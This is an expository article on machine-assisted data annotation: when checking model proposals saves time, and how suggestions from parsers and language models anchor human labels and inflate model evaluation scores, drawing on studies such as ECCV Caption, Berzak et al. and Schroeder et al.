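As a safeguard, Ding and colleagues included a control task with three links among each worker's 20 tasks, and kept only the work of people who passed it. They don't report what the three links were, so readers can't tell whether the control would exclude someone who accepted every link. It would do so only if at least one link was wrong and workers had to reject it to pass.

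Even three wrong links would be a weak test of someone who is somewhat lenient. If the three decisions are independent, a worker with an undercorrection rate of *u* rejects all three with probability (1 − *u*)³. Someone who accepts a fifth of wrong links would pass 51% of the time, and someone who accepts half would pass 12.5%. The control can therefore make the group of workers more careful on average, but it can't measure how many wrong links they accepted in the main task.

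The plausibility of the wrong answers also matters. When Chun and colleagues asked people to judge matches between captions and photographs for ECCV Caption, they included one original match and one random mismatch as controls in each batch of 20 pairs. They checked batches with wrong answers to these controls by hand, and rejected 807 of the 2,969 batches submitted.

Controls like these help catch people who aren't looking. But a worker who rejects a caption about tennis for a picture of zebras may still accept "two men" for a picture of one man. Chun and colleagues found such errors in the finished dataset, including a baseball bat in place of a tennis racket.

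Their workers could also give intermediate answers, so the acceptance rate depends on what counts as a "yes". For the first choices of VSRN, one of the models that proposed matches, workers answered "100% YES" 54.4% of the time and "Partially YES" another 31.6%. The dataset counts both as matches, giving an acceptance rate of 86%. A project that needed every detail to be right would count only "100% YES", giving a rate of 54.4%.

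### How the proposing model shapes the labels

Even perfectly careful annotators would produce a skewed dataset if the proposals were skewed, because they can't confirm a label they aren't shown. Chun and colleagues measured this effect using five models, each of which had proposed its five best matches for every caption or photograph. They worked out what the dataset would have looked like if only one model had made proposals, then scored all five models on each of these smaller datasets.

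The table shows the percentage of captions for which a model's first-choice photograph was a confirmed match, counting "Partially YES" as half a match.

| Source of the proposals | PVSE's score | VSRN's score | PCME's score | ViLT's score | CLIP's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only PVSE | **76.5** | 68.0 | 67.7 | 59.5 | 51.7 |
| Only VSRN | 63.6 | **80.1** | 64.3 | 59.8 | 51.5 |
| Only PCME | 67.6 | 69.0 | **77.3** | 58.8 | 52.6 |
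| Only ViLT | 45.3 | 51.1 | 46.0 | **62.0** | 42.8 |
| Only CLIP | 42.0 | 47.2 | 44.1 | **49.3** | **49.3** |
| All five models | 76.6 | 80.1 | 77.4 | 72.4 | 64.3 |

Each model ranks first on the dataset built from its own proposals, though CLIP ties with ViLT for first on CLIP's dataset. ViLT ranks fourth on the datasets built from PVSE, VSRN and PCME proposals, and first on its own. CLIP ranks last on every dataset except its own.

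Lenient workers can't explain these changes, because every row draws on the same human judgments. The datasets differ in which of those judgments they include. When PVSE makes the proposals, its first choice is always among the pairs that people judged. If VSRN's first choice isn't among PVSE's five, the dataset counts it as wrong, even if people accepted it when VSRN proposed it.

Chun and colleagues measure the bias as the average difference between the models' scores on a smaller dataset and their scores when all five make proposals. For the dataset built from PVSE's proposals, this is

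$$\frac{0.1 + 12.1 + 9.7 + 12.9 + 12.6}{5} \approx 9.5 \text{ points}$$

PVSE's own score hardly changes, while the other four models lose an average of 11.8 points. On CLIP's dataset, the four models other than CLIP lose an average of 27.8 points. PVSE, VSRN and PCME do fairly well on one another's datasets, probably because they tend to propose similar matches. All three learned from MS-COCO captions alone, while ViLT and CLIP also learned from much larger collections.

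The bias shrinks as more models make proposals, so Chun and colleagues recommend using several. Part of this improvement comes from the measure itself, which treats the five-model dataset as the standard, so the bias must reach zero once all five are included. A sixth model that found good matches the others had missed would still score lower for them. The benefit of adding a model therefore depends on how different its proposals are.

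The re-annotation by Tsipras and colleagues has this limitation too. All ten of their classifiers had trained on ImageNet, so they may share its blind spots. Annotators could not select a label unless it was the official one or among at least one classifier's top five guesses.

A rule about which images people see can have a similar effect. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) describes another relabelling of the validation set, in which models proposed labels and five people judged each label. They were told to answer "yes" or "no" only if they were 95% sure, and "maybe" otherwise. But if all the models agreed with the official label, the researchers kept it without asking anyone. That left 25,111 of the 50,000 images unchecked, including any where the models had learned to repeat a mistake in ImageNet's label.

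Under the resulting labels, 14.9% of images fit more than one class, compared with 33.3% for Volkov and colleagues, whose annotators looked at every image and could add any of the 1,000 classes. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to an early instruction to label every visible object, so the unchecked images may explain only part of the gap. They also warn that seeing models' predictions while working may have nudged their annotators towards certain labels.

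## When does checking a machine's proposal cost less than labelling from scratch?

Projects accept these limits because checking a label can take far less time than producing one. The time saved depends on how often the proposals are right and what annotators do with the wrong ones.

### A model of time and accuracy

Suppose every item needs exactly one label. A machine proposes it, and an annotator either accepts the proposal or replaces it. Checking takes *V* seconds per item, and each replacement takes another *C* seconds. The share of proposals that are right is *p*, the undercorrection rate is *u*, the overcorrection rate is *o*, and the share of replacements that are right is *a*.

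The annotator replaces some right proposals by mistake, along with the wrong ones they catch, so the share of items they replace is

$$r = p\,o + (1-p)(1-u)$$

The expected time per item and the final accuracy are then

$$T = V + rC \qquad A = p(1-o) + ra$$

In an invented example, labelling from scratch takes 30 seconds and gives the right label 90% of the time. Checking takes 10 seconds, and replacing a label is as slow and as accurate as labelling from scratch, so *C* is 30 and *a* is 0.9. The annotator rejects 5% of right proposals and accepts 30% of wrong ones.

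If 80% of the proposals are right, the annotator replaces 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 18% of them. The time is 10 + 0.18 × 30 = 15.4 seconds, and the accuracy is 0.76 + 0.18 × 0.9 = 92.2%. The table compares this annotator with a more careful one who catches every wrong proposal.

| Proposals that are right | Time if *u* = 30% | Accuracy if *u* = 30% | Time if *u* = 0 | Accuracy if *u* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
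| 20% | 27.1 s | 70.3% | 34.3 s | 91.9% |
| 50% | 21.3 s | 81.3% | 25.8 s | 94.8% |
| 80% | 15.4 s | 92.2% | 17.2 s | 97.6% |

When 80% of proposals are right, the less careful annotator takes about half as long as someone labelling from scratch and is slightly more accurate. When 50% are right, correcting proposals is still faster than labelling from scratch but almost nine points less accurate. The two methods are equally accurate when about 74% of proposals are right.

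Time saved is therefore a poor measure of whether proposals help. When only 20% of proposals are right, the careful annotator would be faster labelling from scratch, but the less careful one still finishes sooner with the proposals because each error they miss saves them 30 seconds of correction.

For an annotator who makes no mistakes in checking, and who takes as long to replace a label as to produce one from scratch, there is a simple rule. Write *S* for the time from scratch. Correction takes *V* + (1 − *p*)*S*, which is less than *S* when

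$$p > \frac{V}{S}$$

Checking proposals saves time only if the share that are right is greater than the checking time divided by the labelling time, which is one third in this example.

Accuracy has its own break-even point. If replacements are as accurate as labels from scratch, it comes where

$$p(1-o)(1-a) = (1-p)\,u\,a$$

The left side covers correct proposals that the annotator accepts on items they would have mislabelled alone. The right side covers wrong proposals that they accept on items they would have labelled correctly alone. This assumes that the machine's mistakes are unrelated to the annotator's. If the same items are hard for both, correct proposals prevent fewer of the annotator's mistakes, and the break-even point rises.

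The accuracy formula also rests on a generous assumption, that annotators who reject a right proposal still end up with the right label 90% of the time. To do so, they would usually have to go back to the label they had just rejected. If they never do, accuracy is 88.6% when 80% of proposals are right, which is worse than labelling from scratch, and the share of right proposals needed to break even rises from 74% to 84%.

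The rates and times are not independent either. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, a thesis that includes *Bias in the Loop*, reports that annotators are less likely to correct an error if they have to supply the right value. A slow correction step could therefore raise *u* as well as *C*.

Finally, the model compares two ways of getting the same label, so it leaves out the value of any extra faults a tagger might record, such as the rudeness in the Moon reply.

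### When producing the label is the slow part

Drawing a tight box around an object in a photograph is fiddly, but you can see at a glance whether an existing box is roughly in the right place. In *We don't need no bounding-boxes*, Papadopoulos, Uijlings and colleagues (2016) used this difference to train an object detector without asking anyone to draw boxes. They started with photographs and a list of the kinds of object in each. A program proposed a box for each kind, and annotators pressed one key to accept it or another to reject it. The researchers retrained the detector on the accepted boxes, used the rejected ones to narrow the search, and repeated the process for objects that still had no accepted box.

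A check took 1.6 seconds on average. In an earlier project, crowdworkers took 26 seconds to draw a box, or 42 seconds with quality control. Checking took 5.8 hours in total, while drawing all the boxes at those speeds would have taken 33 to 53 hours, six to nine times as long. The overall saving was smaller than the 16- to 26-fold difference between a single check and a single drawing because, judging by the totals, annotators made about three checks for every box they would have had to draw.

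The detector trained on verified boxes was slightly worse. Its mean average precision, a standard score for object detection, was 45%, compared with 51% for a detector trained on drawn boxes. But with only 5.8 hours of drawing, the score would have been 30% to 33%. Verification was the better choice when time was short, but a project that had 33 hours and wanted the best detector would have done better to draw the boxes.

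Part of the saving came from accepting boxes that fitted less closely than drawn ones. Annotators were supposed to say "yes" if the overlap between the proposed box and the ideal one was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. Their error rates were 14.8% for "yes" and 8.5% for "no", but most of these mistakes involved borderline boxes and did the detector little harm.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried asking annotators who rejected a box whether it contained only part of the object, included too much background, did both, or missed the object altogether. The program then found the objects in fewer checks, but each check took 2.4 seconds instead of 1.6. The total time rose to 7.7 hours, and the resulting detector scored the same as with the simpler question.

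### When the annotator has to read everything anyway

Labelling an item from scratch takes time to understand the item and record the answer. A proposal mainly saves recording time, which is nearly all of the work when annotators draw boxes but may be very little when they assess a long chatbot answer. Suppose an annotator needs four minutes to read an answer and look up its claims, and 20 seconds to write down the fault. If the annotator still does all the reading, a proposal can save at most 20 of the 260 seconds, or about 8%.

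Annotators can save more time by reading less, but then they are more likely to accept wrong proposals and to miss faults that the machine didn't flag. Some projects may save no time at all. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites Schroeder and colleagues' finding that seeing a language model's labels did not make annotators faster.

Labelling each word in a text as a noun, verb or other part of speech falls between these extremes. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz (1993) tested two ways of doing this at the start of work on the Penn Treebank, a collection of 4.5 million words of American English. Four annotators with graduate training in linguistics each labelled four texts by hand, then corrected a program's labels on four others. Labelling by hand took 44 minutes per 1,000 words, and correcting took 20.

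Correcting also gave better labels. Compared with a carefully checked reference version, the error rate was 5.4% for labels from scratch and 4.0% for corrected ones. The program's own error rate was 9.6%. (The paper later gives 5.4% as the error rate after correction, but this seems to be a slip, since it is the figure for labelling by hand.)

Correcting the program's labels took nearly half as long as labelling from scratch, even though fewer than one in ten were wrong, probably because annotators had to read every word to find the errors. If changing a label took as long as assigning one by hand, fixing every error would account for only about four of the 20 minutes spent on correction.

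The experiment's design somewhat favoured correction. The annotators had 15 hours of training in correcting and only six in labelling by hand, and they did the correcting last, when they had more practice. These advantages are unlikely to explain a twofold difference in speed, but they could explain much of the smaller difference in accuracy.

*Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023) reports a more carefully balanced experiment. Four annotators analysed the syntax of Czech sentences, deciding which other word each word depends on and how. Each annotator worked both from scratch and from a program's proposals, and no annotator saw the same text twice. The program got both decisions right for roughly nine words in ten.

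The paper reports that working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long on average as working with proposals. That figure appears to be an average of the individual ratios, pulled up by one annotator who worked two to three times as fast with proposals in most sessions. Adding up everyone's minutes gives a ratio of about 1.4, which is a better guide to what a project would pay. The benefit varied a lot between people, and two of the four annotators each took longer with proposals in one of the four set-ups.

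Accuracy was about the same with or without proposals. Annotators with no other aids labelled 95.0% of words correctly when they started from proposals and 94.5% when they didn't, a difference well within the margin of error. Experts built the reference labels by comparing all four annotations of each text and settling the disagreements. This would expose any mistake by the program that only the annotators who saw it accepted. A mistake that all four annotators shared would remain in the reference labels, but it would raise the measured accuracy of both methods.

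A smaller test found a similar saving for emotion labels. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two people reviewed a language model's yes/no labels on 40 Polish texts, with 24 labels per text for qualities such as "sad", "ironic" or "offensive". The same people then did the task without seeing the model's labels, which took about 50% longer. Checking therefore saved about a third of the time.

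Agreement was slightly lower in the blind condition, and the team chose checking for the other 160 texts. The time saved is a good reason for that choice, but the higher agreement among checkers is not, because both people had seen the same proposals. The test had no independent labels for judging which method was more accurate.

### What a wrong proposal costs

Averages like these combine quick confirmations with slow corrections. Nathan Beck and colleagues timed the two separately in *Beyond Active Learning* (2023). Volunteers labelled about 100 images from each of four datasets, using a tool whose suggestions were right half the time. To fix a wrong suggestion, they chose another label from a menu or typed it. Most took three to four times as long to fix a wrong suggestion as to confirm a right one.

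In the model above, confirming a label takes *V* and fixing one takes *V* + *C*. The invented times of 10 and 40 seconds are at the top of the measured range.

Beck, Killamsetty and colleagues use a simpler formula, which multiplies the number of right suggestions by the time needed to confirm one and the number of wrong suggestions by the time needed to fix one. They assume that fixing a wrong suggestion takes as long as labelling from scratch, but they did not time people who had no suggestion. Under this assumption, a wrong suggestion never makes labelling slower than having no suggestion.

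Suppose confirming a suggested label takes one unit of time, fixing one takes four, and half the suggestions are right. Each label then takes 2.5 units on average. If labelling from scratch also takes four units, suggestions reduce labelling time by 38%. But if one of the four units spent fixing a label is spent reading and rejecting the suggestion, labelling from scratch takes only three, and the reduction is 17%.

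The timings also leave out images that the volunteers labelled wrongly, including any on which they accepted a wrong suggestion. A project would therefore need to measure separately how often its labellers accept wrong suggestions.

In many projects, the proposals improve as the work goes on. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) describes a program for analysing medieval Latin syntax, built by alternating annotation and training over nine rounds. In the first round, the annotator changed 54.3% of the program's decisions about words, and a sentence took 2.57 minutes. From the fifth round on, the annotator changed about 14% to 18%, and by the end a sentence took 0.50 minutes.

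Better proposals can't account for all of this. Even if all the time had gone into corrections, a fall from 54.3% to 16% would have reduced it only to about 0.76 minutes. The remaining difference may come from practice, shorter sentences or easier corrections. Any project that compares its early and late rounds will tend to attribute some of the annotator's improvement to the machine.

The share of corrections also stopped falling, which the paper attributes partly to ambiguous sentences in the Latin text that will always need some manual adjustment. After about four rounds, further training mostly improved accuracy and no longer saved much time.

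### Timings with recent language models

Language models can now propose labels for tasks that once required a specially trained program, and several 2026 studies report how much time this saves.

In *AnnoABSA*, Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues (2026) tested machine suggestions for detailed labelling of opinions in text. For "The pizza was delicious", an annotator might have to mark "pizza" as the thing being discussed, give it a category such as food, mark "delicious" as the opinion and record that it is positive. A language model suggested these labels after seeing the ten most similar examples that people had already labelled. Expert annotators took about 24 seconds per example with suggestions and 35 without, a statistically significant saving of 30.5%. This is close to the saving in the Polish test, and both tasks involve several labels for a fairly short text.

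The savings were much larger in *GAIDA* (Mesabah, Elhosary and colleagues, 2026), a study of forms and shop receipts. The annotator had to give each piece of text one of four labels on the forms, or one of 25 on the receipts. A language model's proposals had F1 scores of 79% on the forms and 87% on the receipts. Reviewing them took up to 73.7% less time than assigning the labels by hand.

That figure probably overstates what a real project would save. The annotator could see the correct labels throughout and was timed until their own labels matched, so they didn't have to work out any answers and couldn't finish with a wrong one. The study therefore measures how much clicking the proposals save, but not the thinking that both methods would normally require. It also had only one annotator, who always labelled the images by hand first and reviewed proposals for them a week later, when the images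 were more familiar.

Annotating recorded stories in Mandarin requires more judgment. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), people spent an average of three minutes per file checking a model's annotations, or about 21 hours in all. The whole process took 24 hours, compared with an estimated 69 for manual annotation. The 65% saving is plausible but depends on that estimate, because the researchers did not time people annotating the full set by hand.

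Even a modest percentage saving in time can be worthwhile for long documents. *CitiLink-Minutes* (Campos, 2026) reports that a model's proposals for the metadata of council meeting minutes (details about the meeting itself) saved about two hours per document in a pilot. The saving covers only that part of the annotation.

These percentages all leave out the time it takes to choose a model, write instructions for it and test its proposals. If that took 40 hours, and each item then saved 14.6 seconds, as in the invented example with 80% of proposals right, the project would need to label almost 10,000 items before it saved any time overall. A team that already runs a checker on its chatbot's outputs has done most of this work, so it may benefit from verification on a much smaller sample.

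### Leaving some proposals unchecked

Skipping the check altogether is the cheapest option. In *Towards Integrating ChatGPT into Satellite Image Annotation Workflows*, Beck, Kemeter and colleagues (2025) looked at when a project might do this. They had an expert classify the land use in a set of satellite images, then compared the expert's labels with those of 15 other annotators, some human and some automated, who differed in skill and price.

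The researchers then simulated a procedure that kept the model's labels with high certainty scores and sent the other images to people to label. This cut the total cost by more than half with little loss of quality. If human labels made up almost all of the cost and all cost the same, people must have labelled fewer than half the images.

This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. Nobody checks its confident mistakes, so a kind of land that it consistently mislabels could enter the dataset with the wrong label. The result also comes from a simulation with a single set of images, and the right confidence cut-off could be different elsewhere.

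Checking every proposal can still lower accuracy, because annotators replace some right labels with wrong ones as well as fixing wrong ones. The annotator in the model rejects 5% of right proposals and accepts 30% of wrong ones. If they never return to a label they have rejected, and 98% of the proposals are right, then for every 100 items they spoil about 4.9 right labels and fix about 1.3 wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 98% to 94.4%, and the checking takes more than ten seconds per item. With these error rates, checking lowers accuracy once more than about 93% of the proposals are right.

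## How much do machine suggestions change the labels people give?

People who check a machine's proposals may give different labels than they would have given alone. Researchers measure the difference by having people label the same material with and without suggestions. Counting how many suggestions people accept isn't enough, because they would have given some of those labels anyway.

### Separating copying from coincidence

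*Social tags* (Suchanek, Vojnović and Gunawardena, 2008) examines how suggestions affect the keywords, or tags, that people attach to web pages. Tagging websites often suggest tags that earlier users chose for the same page. The paper concludes from a study with more than 4,000 participants that suggestions may have prompted about a third of the tags people applied.

Bollen and Halpin (2009), in *The Role of Tag Suggestions in Folksonomies*, explain the calculation and apply it to an experiment of their own. It compares how often people's tags match a list of suggestions when they can see the list and when they can't. Suppose people copy a share *c* of their tags from the list and choose the rest exactly as they would have without it. If *m*₀ is the share of tags that match when the list is hidden and *m*₁ the share that match when it is visible, then

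$$m_1 = c + (1-c)\,m_0 \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{1 - m_0}$$

Bollen and Halpin asked 222 people to tag 11 websites, and randomly assigned each person to see either seven popular tags for each site or none. When people saw the list, 57% of their tags were on it, compared with 35% when they didn't. That makes *c* equal to 0.22/0.65, or about a third, which agrees with the earlier study. The other matching tags, about 23% of all tags from people who saw the list, are ones they would have thought of themselves. The value of *c* varied from 0.20 to 0.50 between websites.

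The formula counts someone as copying whether they see "recipes" and realise it is the best description or click on it without thinking.

Both groups applied about 33 tags per person, so the suggested tags replaced others. The tags they replaced were rare ones that only a few people think of, which is a problem for a project that asks people for tags to find what a machine missed. People may not notice the influence. According to Bollen and Halpin, the vast majority of users in the earlier study said they generally paid no attention to suggested tags.

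Rader and Wash (2008), by contrast, found that users of the bookmarking website del.icio.us chose tags out of personal habit rather than by imitating other people. The experiments are better evidence that suggestions can change tags, because they randomly assigned who saw the suggestions. But people tagging their own bookmarks have a reason to stick to their own vocabulary that participants in an experiment lack, so the experiments' figure of a third may be too high for them.

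### Two parsers with the same score

Tags for a web page have no single right answer, so those studies can't show whether suggestions made the labels worse. Syntax has much clearer rules. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) tested how suggestions affect syntactic labels, using 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. For each word, annotators recorded the part of speech, which other word it depends on, and the type of relation between the two.

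The five annotators were students with two months of training and another five months' experience with this kind of text. For each sentence, the researchers randomly assigned four of them different jobs. One analysed the sentence from scratch, and another corrected that analysis. The other two corrected the output of Turbo and RBG, two parsers (programs that analyse syntax). The correctors didn't know whether a person or a program had produced the analysis. They had to act on every line, even to approve it, so they couldn't accept a label just by overlooking it.

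Each sentence therefore had three versions of the ground truth, one from people alone and one from the corrected output of each of the two parsers. The table gives the percentage of words for which each parser got both the dependency and its type right, measured against each version.

| Ground truth | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| Corrected from Turbo's output | **89.2** | 84.9 |
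| Corrected from RBG's output | 84.4 | **87.9** |

The parsers' output was the same in every row, so whether the comparison showed a tie, a clear win for Turbo or a clear win for RBG depended only on which program's output the annotators had started from. Each model in the ECCV Caption study also did best on a dataset built from its own proposals, but there the cause was which matches people were given to judge. In the parser comparison, people judged every word, and the proposals changed their answers.

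On average, a parser gained 6.3 points when annotators had corrected its own output. It gained about 2.5 points even when they had corrected the other parser's output, because the two parsers make some of the same choices and annotators left those choices unchanged. A project therefore can't avoid the problem just by testing a different parser from the one that made the suggestions.

Berzak and colleagues had the fifth student judge the words on which the versions differed, without knowing where each label came from. The judges preferred the human-made version to the one based on Turbo in 62% to 64% of disagreements, depending on the type of label. They preferred it to the version based on RBG in 57% to 61% of disagreements, though the 57% figure, for parts of speech, was not statistically significant.

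The difference in quality was smaller than the difference in scores. The human-made and Turbo-based versions differed on the dependencies of 444 of the 6,979 words. If the judges were always right, the human-made version was better on about 284 of these and worse on 160, a net advantage of less than 2% of all words. By comparison, Turbo's score for dependencies rose by 4.6 points.

This seems to contradict the Penn Treebank study, in which people made fewer errors when they corrected a program's labels than when they labelled by hand. The most likely explanation is that a second person reviewed the human-made labels in Berzak and colleagues' experiment. That is a fair way to make a good ground truth, but it means the experiment compared two people's work with one person's corrections. It doesn't show that one annotator labelling by hand would have made fewer errors than one annotator correcting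 a parser.

### Mistakes that follow the machine

Suggestions can also change the kind of error people make. In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010), two people labeled parts of speech in 50 sentences by hand and later corrected machine-generated labels on the same sentences. Half of the sentences had labels from a program that is right for 96.4% of words, and half had labels from one that is right for 81.6%.

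| Annotator | Program | Accuracy by hand | Accuracy after correcting |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | Good | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| More accurate | Poor | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Less accurate | Good | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| Less accurate | Poor | 94.6% | 95.2% |

The less accurate annotator improved with both programs. The more accurate one gained nothing from the good program and dropped from 98.1% to 95.8% with the poor one. Each half had only about 500 words, so that drop is about 12 words. Fort and Sagot thought these mistakes were so obvious that they must have come from lapses in concentration.

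The more accurate annotator made scattered errors when labeling by hand. When correcting the good program's labels, the same person labeled four past participles as adjectives, a mistake the program tends to make. The other annotator also made this mistake four times in those sentences.

Systematic errors like this are harder to find than scattered ones, because two annotators who accept the same wrong label won't disagree. A model trained on the labels can also learn the mistake as though it were a rule.

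### Crowdworkers with suggestions from GPT-4

Language models can now suggest labels for tasks that call for much more interpretation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowdworkers on two sets of conversations. (Their later abstract gives 350.) The main set was 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about vaccines and community support during the COVID-19 pandemic. Workers chose which of 20 labels applied to each excerpt, such as "mistrust or skepticism" or "getting back to normal".

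One group worked without help. The others saw labels that GPT-4 had chosen, in one of three forms:

- a list headed "Suggested tags"
- the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI"
- labels already highlighted among the answer options

Five people in each group labelled every excerpt, and the researchers kept a label if at least three of the five gave it. The crowd also gave 40% of GPT-4's labels when it saw no suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when it did, whichever form the suggestions took. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI evidently did little to reduce their influence.

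If the crowd kept all the labels it would have given anyway, it also adopted roughly 70% to 80% of the GPT-4 labels it would otherwise have left out. Individual workers may have accepted suggestions at a lower rate, because voting magnifies a shift that affects everyone. For example, if each of five people independently has a 45% chance of giving a certain label, the label wins a majority 41% of the time. If a suggestion raises each person's chance by 25 points, to 70%, the label wins a majority 84% of the time, an increase of 43 points.

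Asking more people is a standard way to cancel out mistakes, but it works only when the mistakes are unrelated. When everyone has seen the same suggestion, a larger panel can strengthen the suggestion's effect.

### How the model's score rises

A project that used these labels to test GPT-4 would get a very flattering result. Schroeder and colleagues measured it with the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

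F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. Suppose a model gives ten labels and people give seven, with four in common. Precision is 4/10, recall is 4/7 and F1 is 0.47. Now suppose people see the model's labels first and give ten, eight of which match. Precision and recall are both 8/10, so F1 is 0.80, although the model's labels haven't changed.

The real figures were similar. GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 labels was 0.47 when the ground truth came from people working alone, and 0.79 when it came from people who had seen its suggestions as a list. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, went from 0.44 to 0.79 when the researchers repeated the experiment with its suggestions. The increase varied by label. GPT-4's score for "trust, rapport, and relationships" rose from 0.28 to 0.82, while its score for discussion of the future after the pandemic stayed at 0.81.

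The suggestions would also have changed what a researcher concluded about the conversations. Without them, the crowd applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, making it the rarest personal motive for getting vaccinated. With GPT-4's list, the crowd applied it to 19 excerpts, and it tied for second most common.

Some projects build the ground truth even more directly from the model's answers. In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of persuasion by AI agents posing as people online, a language model labelled comments for cognitive biases, and two people marked the labels they judged wrong. The researchers reversed the labels each person had marked to make that person's ground truth, and the model scored 94.7% and 96.0% against these.

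When the ground truth is built this way, accuracy is the share of the model's labels that the annotator didn't mark as wrong. The two annotators disagreed with the model fairly often about whether emotional language counted as a bias, so they weren't accepting everything. But the figures are still acceptance rates, and they don't show how often the model would match someone who hadn't seen its answers.

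### Time and confidence

GPT-4's suggestions slowed people down in a study by Schroeder and colleagues, who had expected them to save time. People working alone took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, while those with suggestions took 66 seconds if the labels were already highlighted and about 78 if they were in a list.

The assisted groups also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, so the timings aren't good evidence that suggestions slowed people down. If that question took 15 seconds, the group with highlighted labels would have spent slightly less time on the labels themselves than people working alone. The study found no time saving, but it can't rule out a small one.

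People who saw suggestions felt they understood the task better and were more confident in their answers, but their performance on two check questions didn't change significantly. The researchers had chosen easy questions, on which nearly everyone in an earlier trial agreed, so the check might have missed a real improvement or decline on harder excerpts. Still, a project shouldn't treat annotators' greater confidence as a sign that their labels are better.

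### Experts and a model's list of topics

Crowdworkers may be unusually easy to influence because they have little knowledge of the subject. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) instead worked with four experts in international policy, who analysed long interviews about AI policy in India.

The experts began by deciding what topics the interviews covered. Two worked alone, and their combined list had 27 topics. The other two saw a list of 22 topics from GPT-4, and their combined list had 12. They mostly grouped or removed GPT-4's topics and added few of their own. The two pairs had different interviews, so some of the difference may come from the interviews themselves.

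All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five of these were missing from GPT-4's list, including "policing and surveillance", which the experts strongly defended even though it took up only a small part of the interviews. On average, the five missing topics applied to 6.7% of the text in this stage. Bollen and Halpin found the same loss of uncommon labels in social tagging, and here it affected people who knew the subject well.

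In the next stage, the experts assigned topics from the final list to each paragraph of four new interviews. Each expert labeled one interview alone and another with GPT-4's labels, and each interview had one expert working each way. With GPT-4's labels, average speed rose from 96 to 225 words per minute, excluding one expert who had been interrupted. Agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.44 to 0.72. The increase ranged from 0.09 to 0.48 across the four interviews.

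As in the crowdworker study, the model's apparent quality rose too. GPT-4's precision was 44% when measured against the labels of experts working alone and 71% against the labels of experts who had seen its answers. Its recall rose from 58% to 80%.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the experts had anchored on the model's output. The results support this, but a study of four people can't establish how large the effect would be for experts in general. Only one expert labelled each interview alone, so the study also doesn't show how often two experts working alone would agree. If that figure were also about 0.44, GPT-4's unaided score would be as good as another expert's, and the problem with the suggestions would be lost variety more than lost accuracy.

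### Why agreement between annotators rises

Shared suggestions also raise agreement between annotators, sometimes by a lot. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, five people working without suggestions all gave the same GPT-4 label 8% of the time. This rose to 38% when GPT-4's labels were already highlighted.

Machine suggestions also raise agreement between annotators on simpler labels. Berzak and colleagues point out that the Penn Treebank's annotators agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech labels when they worked by hand and 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. In Fort and Sagot's experiment, agreement corrected for chance rose from 0.947 to 0.983 with the good program's labels.

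Some of this extra agreement comes from real improvement. With the good program, Fort and Sagot's less accurate annotator became more accurate, which would bring the two people's labels closer together even if neither copied the program's suggestions.

Berzak and colleagues also had two people analyse each of 300 newspaper sentences without a program's suggestions, and had a different person review each analysis. The two versions agreed on 95.7% of parts of speech. The best programs at the time scored over 97% on similar text, but part of their lead may come from the way people made the test. Its ground truth came from the Penn Treebank, whose annotators had corrected a program's labels. The programs had also trained on the Penn Treebank and learned its conventions, which would raise their scores in any case.

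### Do people move towards the machine because it is right?

People may change their labels because the machine's suggestions show them something they missed. If so, the higher scores are justified, and the labels from people working alone are the faulty ones. Testing this requires a standard that doesn't depend on either group's labels.

Schroeder and colleagues had no such standard. Their crowdworkers often disagreed with one another when working alone, and a noisy ground truth lowers even an excellent model's score. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 also agreed with each other more (an F1 of 0.62) than either did with the unaided crowd. Both models might have been right, or they might have applied the labels in a similar way to each other but differently from people. Neither 0.47 nor 0.79 can therefore be taken as GPT-4's true score. Choi and colleagues had no independent standard for the paragraph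 labels either, so their study shows that experts moved towards GPT-4 but doesn't show whether this made their labels more accurate.

Fort and Sagot compared their annotators' labels with the Penn Treebank's. By that measure, the reply holds for the less accurate annotator but not for the more accurate one. But they also found that the more accurate annotator's hand labels were better than the Penn Treebank's in the sentences where the poor program later did the most damage.

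The best test comes from the blind judges in Berzak and colleagues' study, who preferred the parser-based label in 36% to 43% of disagreements. The programs therefore corrected a fair number of human mistakes but introduced more than they corrected.

The results depended on whether the parsers agreed. When an annotator had approved a label that only one parser proposed, and an annotator working without suggestions had chosen a different label, judges preferred the unaided choice 74% to 85% of the time. When both parsers had proposed the approved label, judges preferred the unaided choice only 52% to 58% of the time. At least for syntax, approving a label that only one parser proposed is therefore much riskier than approving one that both proposed.

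*WhoSaidIt* (2026) shows that a model can correctly identify labels that people miss. Annotators labeled attributes of speakers, such as "male", from text in several languages, and saw a language model's answers only after giving their own. An expert then settled a set of disputed cases. Measured against the expert's decisions, the original labels had a precision above 90% for eight of the nine attributes, but recall was often only about 50%, meaning that annotators had missed about half of the labels that applied.

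This recall was measured on cases the researchers chose because of disagreement, so it would probably be higher across the whole dataset. The expert was also studying the model's errors and so had probably seen its answers, which could have biased some decisions towards the model's. Even so, people labelling more than 10,000 items will miss some labels, and a suggestion that prompts them to look again can make the labels more complete.

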